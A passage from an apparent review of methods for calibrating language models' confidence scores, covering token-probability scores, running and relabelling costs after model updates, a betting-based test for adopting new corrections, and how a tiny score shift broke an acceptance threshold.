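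Later answers in a conversation can repeat an earlier mistake, so a thousand labels from 50 conversations would contain less information than a thousand labels from separate questions. Claims from the same biography have a similar problem.

### Running costs and model updates

The True/False score requires token probabilities. Fedorova and colleagues used the 20 most likely tokens and assigned all others zero probability. If "True" is among the 20 and "False" is not, the score is exactly 1, and if neither is, there is no score. Dey and colleagues note that a hosted model may offer token probabilities but not its internal states, which rules out some probes. A developer with access to neither has to rely on stated confidence or on agreement between repeated answers.

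The full method of Fedorova and colleagues adds three steps to every answer: a second call to Qwen3-8B for the raw score, a call to Gemma4-31B to answer the ten questions about the reasoning, and an embedding of the question. Gemma4-31B has about four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, so it may use more computation to read a long reasoning text than Qwen3-8B used to write it. Applying the corrections takes almost no computation.

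The cost of refitting after an update to the answering model depends on the source of the labels. If the questions have an answer key, the developer can ask them again and label the new answers automatically. Human labels apply only to the old answers, so people have to label the new ones. For a collection the size of Liu and Wu's, this would cost the estimated $34,000 again after each update. None of the four studies measured how well an old correction works on a new version of a model.

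Dey and colleagues offer a test that uses some fresh labels to decide whether to adopt a new correction. It works like a series of bets that the new score has a smaller squared error than the old one. It starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction on each labelled question. If the new score is no better, the expected amount never rises above one unit, so the chance of ending with 20 or more is at most 5%. The developer adopts the new score only if the amount reaches 20. The required amount is higher when there are several candidate scores. In 47,400 replays of that case on stored data, the test adopted a better score 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more standard statistical bound.

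The test uses the average over all answers, so the scores for one group can still get worse, as they did for Llama on pre-algebra problems. The developer also has to recheck any threshold used to decide which answers to show. In one of the mathematics tests, the software accepted answers with a score of at least 0.9 and sent the rest to a human. The adapted correction lowered Qwen's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.
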